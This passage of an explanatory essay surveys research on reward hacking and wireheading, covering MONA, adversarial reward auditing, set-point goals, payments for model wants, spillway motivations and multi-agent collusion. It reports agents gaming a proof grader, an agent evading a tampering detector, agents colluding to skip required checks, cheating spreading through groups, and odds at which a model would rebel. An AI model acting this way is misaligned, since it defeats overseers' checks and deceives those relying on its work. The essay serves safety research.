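The tampering detector in the table caught every episode with tampering when Uesato and colleagues tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that kept training against the unchanged detector eventually learned to tamper without setting it off in 46 per cent of episodes.

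A 2016 proposal would make the grader an opponent that also improves. It would search for behaviour that earns a high score but that a person would score badly, and its findings would be used to correct the scoring. Most later work applies this idea to *reward models*, networks that learn from people's comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), researchers searched for answers that a reward model scored above a decent ordinary answer but that were probably bad. They added about 1,000 corrected examples to the training data, trained a new reward model and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. The reward model may have become sound, or it may only have become resistant to this particular search.

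Better evidence comes from training a language model on the improved grader. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that models trained this way drifted less from their starting point, and that a language model judge preferred their answers. Because it is also a language model, the judge may make some of the same errors as the graders.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two opposing models while keeping the reward model fixed, in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. A "Hacker" learned to get high scores without looking suspicious. An "Auditor" learned to estimate, from the reward model's internal activity, the probability $A$ that an answer was genuinely good. They then used the Auditor to train a new model, replacing each reward $R$ with $R \times A^{g}$, where $g$ sets how severe the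 penalty is. With $g=1$, an answer with a score of 8 and an estimated 25 per cent chance of being genuinely good gets a reward of 2.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of coding answers that gamed the tests fell from 56.9 per cent with ordinary training to 18.4 per cent with the Auditor, and the share of correct programs rose slightly. But the model had gamed only 3.8 per cent before any reinforcement learning, so the Auditor limited the increase in gaming without preventing it. Beigi and colleagues stopped updating the Auditor before this final training. They argue that this training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. That is plausible if the new model is similar in size to the Hacker, but less safe to assume if it is much more capable.

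### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build on the short-sightedness that did most of the work in REALab. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is aimed at *multi-step* reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. Training adjusts each step using only that step's own reward,

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A,$$

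where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

One test of MONA uses a grid with two blocks, where the agent is meant to push only one into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 per move, and the episode ends when a camera detects a block entering the hole. The agent can get both blocks in if it first pushes one in front of the camera. If that takes 20 extra moves, it gains an extra 1 and loses 0.20, so an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocks the camera. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for each move it uses to block the camera and receives no approval for it, and training gives those moves no credit for later reward.

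Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two two-step tasks. In one, it wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that a poor program would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests. In the other task, it summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. Ordinary training led the model to hint at nationality in its summaries in ways that a monitor missed. The summaries contained no such hints after MONA training, which used the same monitor and feedback.

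The hints came back when approval depended on outcomes. In this version, a frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the summary's approval was based on how good that decision was. The summarising model could then earn approval by influencing the frozen one. Approval has to reflect whether a step seems sensible in advance, which means giving up some information about whether it worked.

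MONA reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring would be enough for those systems. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as flattering the user.

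In the grid, the overseer's foresight was perfect. With noisier foresight, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but it hacked again when it looked too far ahead. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval that a simple program had learned from examples. In the original study's data, the agent hacked 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training, while with MONA and perfect approval it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath's best run with learned approval also had no hacking, but the agent did the task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat. As Heath acknowledges, this small pilot can't show that learned approval is safe.

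### How much depends on the judge

Each of these methods prevents some ways of getting unearned reward but not others. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still gains if it can make the overseer overrate its current step. Decoupled approval cancels the effect of changes that raise all of a user's scores together, such as when the personal assistant makes her easier to please in general. But if the assistant gets her hooked on games, she will approve of games whenever it asks, and it will learn to offer more of them.

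The protection therefore lasts only as long as the judge can resist the agent's influence. People will not become harder to persuade each time developers train a better model. An adversarial grader can improve along with the agent, but it has to stay ahead, and developers may find it hard to tell whether it has. The obvious choice for a grader as capable as the agent is another AI, perhaps a copy of the agent, but it may share the agent's weaknesses.

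A judge that nobody can influence may still be wrong. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner never looks under the carpet and approves when the robot sweeps dirt there. Her feedback is sincere and reaches the robot intact, so every method described here will train the robot to hide dirt. She would discover the mistake if she waited a week and looked under the carpet before approving. But her approval would then depend on outcomes, which would give the robot a reason to influence what she finds. Designers have to choose between a judge who sees too little and one whose evidence the agent can shape. I expect the right choice to depend on how well people understand the task.

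Developers can also keep one check out of training. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, because their detector worked well until an agent trained against it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Even with a separate check, developers who discard every model that fails and train another until one passes will eventually select a model that the detector can't catch, though much more slowly than if they trained against it. The check is also less useful against an influence-seeker, which would try to pass it.

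## Satisfying or limiting the want for reward

In a third family of designs, developers let an agent want reward but try to make it want only a limited amount, which they then give it. The idea is that an agent certain of receiving that amount has no reason to tamper with its reward, just as a student certain of full marks has no reason to bribe her examiner. Abundant resources weaken several of the restraints on wireheading, but they help these designs, because a developer can give a reward of 1 as easily as a reward of 0.

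### Goals with a set point

Most reward functions describe a quantity to maximise, so more is always better. A *set-point goal* names a target and penalises the agent for straying from it in either direction, much as an animal's body defends its temperature. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, built a simple example for language models. The agent looks after a level $H$, which has a target $H^*$ of 100. At each step it chooses an amount $a_t$ to consume, and the level also changes by a random whole number $\Delta_t$ between −5 and 3:

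$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + \Delta_t.$$

The agent earns 1 for every unit it consumes. If the level is more than 10 away from the target, the agent also loses 10 times the distance, so it loses nothing at a level of 110 and loses 110 at a level of 111. The random changes lower the level by 1 per step on average, so a successful agent consumes about one unit per step in the long run. Without the penalty, it would do best to consume as much as it could at every step.

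In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that an agent with a bounded goal, such as getting a fixed amount of food, has less reason to take extreme measures to get more, and that too much would harm what it cares about. An agent with several such goals also can't make up for a lack of water by eating.

Learning agents did badly at these goals in his tests on a five-by-five grid. The table shows average scores for a random agent, an agent trained by a standard method called DQN, the language model GPT-4o mini, and a short set of handwritten rules.

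| Agent | Food, where more is always better | Food with a set point | Food and drink, each with a set point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN, simplest network | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The DQN agent trained for about a million steps and learned to collect food almost perfectly when more was always better. With a set point it did no better than chance, and two other training methods did slightly worse. Keeping the grid layout fixed raised the DQN score only to about −73. Handwritten rules scored well, so the agents had failed to learn a goal that a programmer could write down in a few lines. We can't tell from the average scores whether the agents overate or starved. The result for GPT-4o mini is much weaker evidence, because the model had only one practice episode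 and one test.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave language models an easier version with no grid. They explained the rules, showed the model its level and each of its rewards after every step, and asked only how much it would consume. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each played ten runs of 100 steps. Both largely succeeded with one level. With two independent levels, they often did well for a while and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for 41 steps, then kept consuming one resource until its level was more than 200 too high. In another, it raised its consumption by about 5 units at a time until, by step 99, it was consuming 325 units and the level was almost 11,000 above the target. Under the formula, its reward for consumption was then 325, and its penalty for the excess was more than 100,000.

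The models lost reward by behaving this way, so it was not reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, but their tests don't distinguish between them. A model may copy the pattern of its own earlier answers, or may fall back on maximising when it is uncertain. It may also neglect one of two goals because its training added different rewards together, so that plenty of one could make up for a lack of another. The researchers chose runs to illustrate kinds of failure and give no overall failure rate. Both models were small and dated from 2024, so later models may do better. Even so, a reward function with a set point evidently does not guarantee that an agent will aim for that point.

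### Why a cap is not enough

Suppose a cleaning robot does acquire a bounded goal, with full reward for ten clean rooms and nothing extra for an eleventh. After cleaning all ten, it is 99 per cent sure that each is clean, so the chance that all ten are clean is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent. If a second inspection cuts its doubt about each room to 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. A third might raise it to 99.999 per cent. The robot can't get more than full reward, but it can always become a little surer of getting it. If inspections carry no penalty, it will never stop, and it might buy better sensors or lock the owner out to keep the floors clean. A patient wireheaded agent keeps defending its reward for the same reason.

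A penalty for too many clean rooms would not help. The robot would leave the eleventh room dirty and inspect the other ten as often as before. A set point limits the quantity it applies to, but not the effort and materials the agent spends on keeping the quantity at that point.

A penalty for effort works better. If each round of inspection carries a penalty of 0.001, the second round is worthwhile because it raises the expected reward by 0.095. The third would add only 0.00099, so the robot stops after the second. But the designer has to anticipate every resource the robot might use and set a sensible penalty for each. Telling the robot to stop at "good enough" has a related weakness. If it still prefers 99.999 per cent to 99.9, the instruction blocks what it prefers, and a clever robot may find a way around it.

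A bounded want also won't limit an agent if any of its other wants are unbounded. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a person's want for oxygen with her want to make the world better. She soon has enough oxygen, but she still wants to make the world better. An AI with many wants, most of them easy to satisfy, would likewise keep acting to satisfy the rest.

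### Meeting the wants that are cheap

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026), Alex Mallen proposes that developers satisfy the unintended wants an AI already has when they can do so without giving up much. He focuses mainly on reward-seekers. If a model wants a high score for its current task, its developers can give it one. If it wants the score to feed into a real training update, they can compute the update and never deploy the result. But they could not, without giving up much, satisfy a model that wanted to disable its monitors or to shape the version of itself that does the company's most important work.

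Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Hunger is not a moral motive, but a hungry person can still be good if she has an honest way to get food. Without that, almost anybody would lie, cheat or steal to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly. He worries that AI developers may do the opposite by penalising a reward-seeker each time they catch it cheating, which leaves the want in place and teaches the model to cheat where they won't notice.

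An unsatisfied want for reward may make an AI try harder, but Mallen argues by analogy with a dog that it can also make the AI less helpful. A hungry dog may obey its trainer better than a well-fed one if obeying is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or somebody has spilled a bag of food nearby, hunger makes it less helpful. Developers hope to use AI for safety research that people can't fully check, which would put them in the position of the trainer who can't see the dog.

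To find out how much a model needs, Mallen suggests this procedure:

1. Take a task like those the model will do in use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for a model that developers catch undermining their control, such as the average reward from recent training.
3. Offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment $S$ and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome if it loses.
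4. Adjust $S$ until the model is roughly indifferent between the two.
5. Repeat with other tasks, to learn how $S$ depends on the task.
6. In use, pay $S$ every time the model appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

The gamble stands for an attempt at subversion that would almost certainly succeed. Suppose a model most wants a reward of 1 and the neutral outcome is a reward of 0. If it values reward in proportion to the amount, it will accept an $S$ of 0.99. If the value grows only as the square root of the amount, 0.98 is enough. Developers have to honor the offers, because a model that expects them to break their word has no reason to choose honestly. Some wants don't fit the procedure. For example, a developer can't honestly run repeated experiments on a model that wants the company to store its weights permanently, because in the end the company will either store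 them or not.

Mallen tried a version of the choice on Claude Opus 4.6 in an ordinary chat. He pasted in a draft of his essay and asked about the Stamp Act's relevance to the American Revolution. He also offered the model either a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, with $5 more for a good answer, or a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two attempts, the model said that it had no lasting wants of this kind but reluctantly took the donation. In the other, it answered the question and declined both offers. Mallen acknowledges that he set up the first attempt wrongly, because he had also capped the gamble's prize at $50, which made the guaranteed donation at least as good. He raised the cap to $60 for the second.

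The trial never reached the step of adjusting $S$, and two answers to one question can't show whether the model has wants that are easy to satisfy. The model had also just read an essay about unintended motives in AI. According to a summary of its reasoning in the second attempt, it denied being a secret reward-seeker, and Mallen suspects it thought its developers would not want it to have such a motive. He says the procedure should rely on what models choose in real tasks, which this trial did not test.

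### How much a payment deters

To see what the payment achieves, let the thing the model wants most be worth 1 to it, and let being caught be worth 0. The payment is then worth 0.99. If the model gives a probability $c$ to its developers keeping their promise, cooperation is worth $0.99c$. If it thinks subversion would succeed with probability $q$, subversion is worth $q$. It will therefore rebel only when

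$$q > 0.99c.$$

A model that is 90 per cent sure of being paid will rebel only if its chance of success is above 0.891. If its developers offer no special payment and the ordinary reward for cooperation is worth only 0.3 to it, it will rebel at any chance above 0.3. An AI that could overpower its developers half the time would therefore rebel only without the special payment.

Making the neutral outcome more generous does not change the threshold, because the procedure sets $S$ at 99 per cent of the way from the neutral outcome to the best one, wherever the neutral outcome lies. As long as a model also gets the neutral outcome when its developers cheat it, a more generous neutral outcome raises the value of cooperating along with the value of rebelling. Developers therefore don't have to threaten a model with a terrible outcome for the payment to work.

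### Telling a model to misbehave in training

Promising a model reward can only influence behaviour that comes from a want. A coding model that has learned to hard-code answers whenever a test is difficult may do so out of habit, in which case the promise would not change its behaviour. Two further methods therefore try to control what a model learns when training rewards it for cheating.

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both traits and showed them on unrelated questions. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered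 in English, though often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this did not happen with a smaller model.

A more serious test used *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes hostile or deceptive in general. Tan and colleagues produced it with three sets of examples: insecure programs, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the general misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Presumably the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, so training changes the model's character less. Two controls support this explanation. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the errors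 in the code did not help, and an instruction that depended on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned the fact.

An ordinary instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out the general misalignment in an inoculated model. These experiments also trained models to imitate fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* cites two reinforcement learning studies in which inoculated models kept hacking after the instruction was removed. One possible reason is that if the instruction always recommends cheating, the model can learn to cheat whatever the prompt contains, and so continues when the instruction is gone.

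### A want to absorb the cheating

Redwood Research proposes teaching a model, before reinforcement learning begins, to want a high score on its current task. This want is called a *spillway motivation*, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam, and it serves as the explanation for cheating in place of an instruction. When a faulty test then rewards cheating, training should strengthen this want and not something worse, such as a desire for power. When the model is in use, developers tell it that its score will be the maximum whatever it does. This satisfies the want, so the model's other motives, which its developers hope are good, determine its behavior.

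Suppose a model can't make a program pass its tests, but could call a command that ends the run early and reports success. In training, it would call the command to get the score. Once deployed, it would already have the score, so it would try to fix the program and admit any failure.

The model has to want a particular kind of score. Redwood compares it to the grade a student has earned under the marking scheme, which does not change if the teacher writes it down wrongly. A student who cares about that grade gains nothing from forging an entry in the gradebook, so the design resists tampering with the record, though it tolerates cheating on the task. If the model instead wanted a large number in some file, it could seize the file, and an outsider who altered the file could control the model. The model should also care only about its present task and believe its developers when they tell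 it how they will score it.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a first test on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers invented an AI character, PRISM-4, that cares about both what users want and its score. They trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, then on examples of it reasoning in character. They then used reinforcement learning on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program could not earn the reward. The model could see all the tests and pass them by hard-coding the answers. During this training, the researchers told the model in the prompt that its score was not guaranteed. When they later told it that its score would be 1 regardless, it cheated less on new problems.

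The worked examples were essential, because without them the model cheated as much with a guaranteed score as it had in training. This casts some doubt on the idea that a want, once described to the model, will account for its behaviour. The test also had only ten new problems. The comparison with inoculation prompting can't settle which method is better, because the inoculated models had no comparable preparation before reinforcement learning.

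Readers of the post raised a more basic concern, that the model might have learned to cheat when the prompt contains certain words and failed to carry the habit over to a different prompt. They asked for tests with prompts only a few words different from the training prompt, and for a model that gets the worked examples but not the documents. A crude rule like this could still reduce cheating in practice, but it would be fragile, and it would not show that the model had a want or that anyone had satisfied it.

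### Effort, growing wants and hidden goals

A satisfied model may stop trying. Suppose that another attempt at a difficult bug takes effort equivalent to 0.02 units of reward and has a 10 per cent chance of success. If success earns the full reward of 1, the attempt is worth 0.1, so the model tries again. If the model is guaranteed a reward and success adds only a bonus of 0.01, the attempt is worth 0.001, so the model gives up. Mallen says that his draft readers disagreed about this point more than any other. Some saw no reason to expect any loss of performance, while others thought the loss would almost certainly make the proposal unworkable. Developers can measure the loss on tasks they know how to check, but Mallen reports no such measurements. He points out that a model that tries less hard for a small bonus is not pursuing reward ruthlessly, so it is probably less likely to seize control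 to get more reward.

Training the model to work hard despite the bonus might restore its effort, but it might also teach the model to want more, which Mallen calls "hedonic adaptation". This resembles the rising set point in the theory of cocaine addiction, where each dose increases the amount the rat needs next time. Developers could measure $S$ again after training and raise it, but if the model came to care mainly about the bonus, no small bonus would be enough. None of these sources tested whether such wants grow in a language model.

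Hidden ambitions are a greater danger. Suppose the model also wants something that only a successful takeover could give it, worth 10 on the same scale. Success is then worth 11, and the model will rebel when $11q$ exceeds the value of cooperating. Satisfying its want for reward raises the threshold for $q$ from about 3 per cent to about 8, which is not much protection. It may even do harm. Mallen notes that a regime which feeds people who are fundamentally opposed to it gives them more time to organise a rebellion. Similarly, a model that no longer has to think about its score can give its full attention to its other aims. He would therefore want some assurance that nearly all of a model's unintended wants take few resources to satisfy.

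That assurance is hard to get. A model may pursue reward for its own sake, or because high scores will help it gain influence later. Payment would satisfy a model with the first motive but barely affect one with the second. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes experiments that changed what models believed about their situation, but all the results were consistent with both motives.

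### Promises and very capable agents

The less a model trusts that a promised payment will be made, the less the promise is worth to it. At 50 per cent trust, the threshold for rebellion falls from 0.891 to 0.495. The model has good reason to be suspicious, because its developers control almost everything it sees and could even train false memories of past payments into it. Developers can build a record of paying exactly what they promised, but this takes care. Even in Mallen's small trial, the transcript shows the model choosing the Against Malaria Foundation, while he reports giving the money to GiveDirectly. The spillway proposal tries to instil trust directly through training. A model that believes whatever it is told about its score is easier to satisfy, but it is also easier for an impostor to manipulate, so Redwood wants it to respond only to scores its developers have approved. The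 experiment with Llama did not test the model against impostors.

None of these methods would restrain an agent that is sure it can win. Whether the payment is enough depends on the agent's own estimate of its chances, so an overconfident agent may rebel when it would probably fail. The choice experiments might not reveal overconfidence, because a model that chooses sensibly in a lottery with stated odds of 99 per cent could still misjudge its own abilities. Forethought, a research organisation with a related proposal for making AIs risk-averse, accepts that the proposal would probably fail for AIs whose rebellion was nearly certain to succeed. One reader objected that such schemes would also remove the warning that a failed early rebellion gives. The reply was that an AI that accepted payment for revealing its misalignment would give the same warning without the damage.

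Developers cannot solve the problem by raising the offer from, say, 99 to 99.99 per cent of what the model wants most, because the threshold is that percentage multiplied by the model's trust in the offer. If the model is 90 per cent sure of receiving what it was offered, no offer of this kind can deter it once it thinks its chance of success is above 90 per cent.

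## How a cooperative group could keep itself from wireheading

Even if no offer can deter an agent that is sure it can win, other agents might stop it. AI agents increasingly work in groups, whose members can check one another's work, refuse to join in wireheading and report it. But a group also has more members who could find a shortcut and spread it to the others.

### What a group adds

Suppose each of 100 members independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking a shortcut. The chance that nobody takes it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one member does is about 63 per cent. If members never learn that someone else has cheated, the group will have one cheat on average. If everyone copies the first cheat, it will have about 63 on average, even though each member is no more likely to find the shortcut alone.

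A hundred exact copies in the same situation might instead all take the shortcut or all refuse it. The chance that any of them took it would then be only 1 per cent, but if it happened, nobody would be left to object. A group whose members differ will fail more often but on a smaller scale, which is an improvement only if the group can contain the failures.

A *shared reward*, one signal that goes to every member, makes failures harder to contain. Suppose ten cleaning robots all get their reward from one camera in the hall, and honest work earns each of them 0.6 per step. If one robot tapes over the lens, all ten get 1. Any robot that removes the tape lowers its own reward by 0.4, so a robot that wants reward has a reason to leave it there. A robot whose goal is a clean floor would remove it anyway. If each robot had its own camera and its own reward, it could report a neighbour that covered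 its lens without losing any reward itself.

Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes an experiment at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of language-model agents worked through ten tasks, such as testing code and querying databases. After each task, each agent judged whether its partner's work was correct, and the pair earned a shared bonus for every accurate verdict. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after checking the complete log of how the partner had done it. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters, and the agents could send at most 1,000 characters per round. In 94 per cent of the ten-task series, the pair colluded to approve work without the log.

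The agents did the tasks correctly 85 to 94 per cent of the time, so an agent that approved unseen work was usually right, while one that followed the rule had to give up most of the bonus. The agents abandoned a check that had become impossible, which is less serious than approving work they knew to be bad. The result is still a warning for any group that relies on mutual checking, because the log was meant to catch the 6 to 15 per cent of tasks done incorrectly. A ban on discussing the rule might not have helped. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash usually agreed openly to break it, but those running on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly decided to break it without discussion.

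### The DeepMind case study

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study of cheating and whistleblowing in a group of 100 AI agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had set out to study how a large group collaborates, not whether it would cheat.

They asked the agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The conjectures ranged from easy exercises to unsolved problems. Every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions but its own mathematical persona, according to the technology site tbreak. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. An automatic grader checked each submission and added every proof it accepted to the library. The agents were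 instructed not to cheat and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15, the agents had honestly solved 37 of the conjectures. Then an agent, prover-theta, got stuck on a problem and found a weakness in the grader that let it get credit without a real proof. It noted the method for future use. Other agents worked out the method from its accepted submissions in the library or learned it through private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get credit for the other 34 conjectures.

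This was reward hacking, since the agents exploited the grader without altering it. But the effect was close to wireheading, because an agent that knew the method could get credit for a conjecture no matter how hard the mathematics was.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the weakness |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
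| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The converts gave in partly because the warning proved to be an empty threat. After watching false proofs pass, one wrote that it "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing to the cheats, because credit for each conjecture went to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, and the conjecture then left the pool. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 472* that honest agents saw they were wasting computing time while the cheats took the remaining conjectures. One convert had tried to win "with math alone" but changed its mind after cheats repeatedly submitted accepted proofs before it could.

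The whistleblowers used every means they had. Prover-beta checked the library, privately warned three others, filed complaints and announced in its journal that it would stop proving until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the weakness with its own test, refused to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the conjectures. Several whistleblowers and some of the converts suggested repairs to the grader.

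None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a channel that nobody read until after the run. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. They also had less than half an hour, and most of the group never learned that anything was wrong.

The researchers call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They doubt that fixing graders one weakness at a time will work, because cheats are fast and persistent. However, a more thorough grader would have stopped this method of cheating, so better institutions supplement good grading rather than replace it. The split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared again in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but the study covers only one model.

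The group was also only partly cooperative, because its members shared their methods but competed for credit. This competition probably affected both the converts and the whistleblowers. With a shared reward, the converts would have been under less pressure, because no agent would have lost anything when another solved a conjecture first. But the whistleblowers would have had less reason to object, because cheats would no longer have been taking credit the whistleblowers might have earned, and every false proof would have raised the whistleblowers' own reward too. The 24 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many members of a fully cooperative group would object.

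### How cheating spreads

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School measured the spread more directly in 17 experiments with six models, summarised in Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026). Coding agents were given an exercise with a faulty test, which they could report but were told not to bypass. In one experiment, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke this rule, compared with 4 per cent of those whose shared records held only legitimate work.

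After Vaid planted a violation in networks of 256 agents, the share of agents breaking the rule rose from 11 to 30 per cent over successive rounds. Warnings from honest agents limited the spread. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how readily cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

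Some shortcuts work only if enough members join in. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, had groups of eight agents choose in each of three rounds whether to collude or stay out. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if at least $t$ agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent otherwise. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent can therefore expect to gain from colluding only if it thinks the group is more likely than not to reach the threshold.

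The agents ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained not to collude. When the threshold was four, the more effective of two training methods cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 per cent. The rate then rose as agents saw collusion succeed. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the threshold was six or eight, early attempts failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

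A group could protect itself by requiring several members to act together before anyone can change how it earns reward. The number required, or threshold, matters a great deal. Suppose each of an agent's seven companions colludes independently with a chance of 36 per cent. If the threshold is four, the agent needs at least three companions to collude. The chance of that is 49 per cent, so a little encouragement is enough to make colluding worthwhile. If the threshold is six, the agent needs at least five, and the chance is only 6 per cent.

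Some evidence on spread is less worrying. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues examined how misaligned ideas pass between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now.

### Why safe members can make an unsafe group

A group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. *Corrigible* agents let people correct them or switch them off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. In its example, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or shut itself off. The table gives the payoff to one system.

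| Its choice | The other acts | The other waits | The other shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Shut off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This system prefers to wait if the other is off or if it expects the other to wait. But if it expects the other to act, acting is worth 3 and waiting only 2. If the other acts with probability $p$, acting is worth $4-p$ and waiting is worth $6-4p$, so the system acts when $p$ is above two thirds. Each would get 6 if both waited, but if each thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, both act and get 3. The DeepMind converts were in a similar position, because honest work was worth less once they expected others to cheat.

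The problem does not depend on rivalry. In the more general version of the game, all the agents receive the same payoff, but they are unsure what it will be, and they know that people sometimes make the wrong decision. Suppose an agent's estimate of what its action would add has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\beta$ measure how error-prone people are. The agent waits for approval when

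$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

If the variance is 4 and $\beta$ is 1, the limit is 2, so an agent that expects its action to add 1 will wait for human approval. Now suppose it has a partner in the same position, and their two actions together produce an extra 3. If the agent expects its partner to act, it expects its own action to add 4, which is over the limit, so it acts without asking. The partner can reason the same way, so both can become too confident to wait, even though neither opposes the other or human approval.

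This result is about agents that calculate expected payoffs, and language models may not behave like them. However, Anderson cites direct evidence about language models from Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. A group can also split a forbidden job into steps that each look harmless. Hackers used copies of Claude this way in 2025 to run an espionage campaign, and got past safeguards that would have caught the whole job. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, also describes failures that nobody can trace to individual agents. Testing members one at a time will miss failures like these.

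### Several judges

If one judge can make a mistake, a group can appoint several. Suppose five judges vote on every proposed change to how the group earns reward, and each wrongly approves a bad change with a chance of 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.009,$$

or about 0.9 per cent. If the five judges are identical, they all make the same mistakes, and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The table adds a case between these two, in which half of each judge's errors come from a blind spot that all five share. The last column assumes that cheats try 50 different bad changes.

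| Judges' errors | A majority approves one bad change | A majority approves at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% | 35% |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 5.1% | 93% |
| Identical | 10% | 99.5% |

Nine independent judges would cut the chance for a single change to about 0.09 per cent. With the shared blind spot, no number of judges could bring it below 5 per cent. Making the judges differ therefore helps more than adding more of them. The last column also shows that even with good judges, the group needs some limit on how often members can try.

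Copies of one model are far from independent. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. Anderson says monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, which is common practice, and ideally come from different model families, which is rarer. Even different families probably share some blind spots, since developers train them on much of the same text. But the DeepMind agents shared one model and still split into cheats and objectors, so copies that have seen different things can reach different verdicts.

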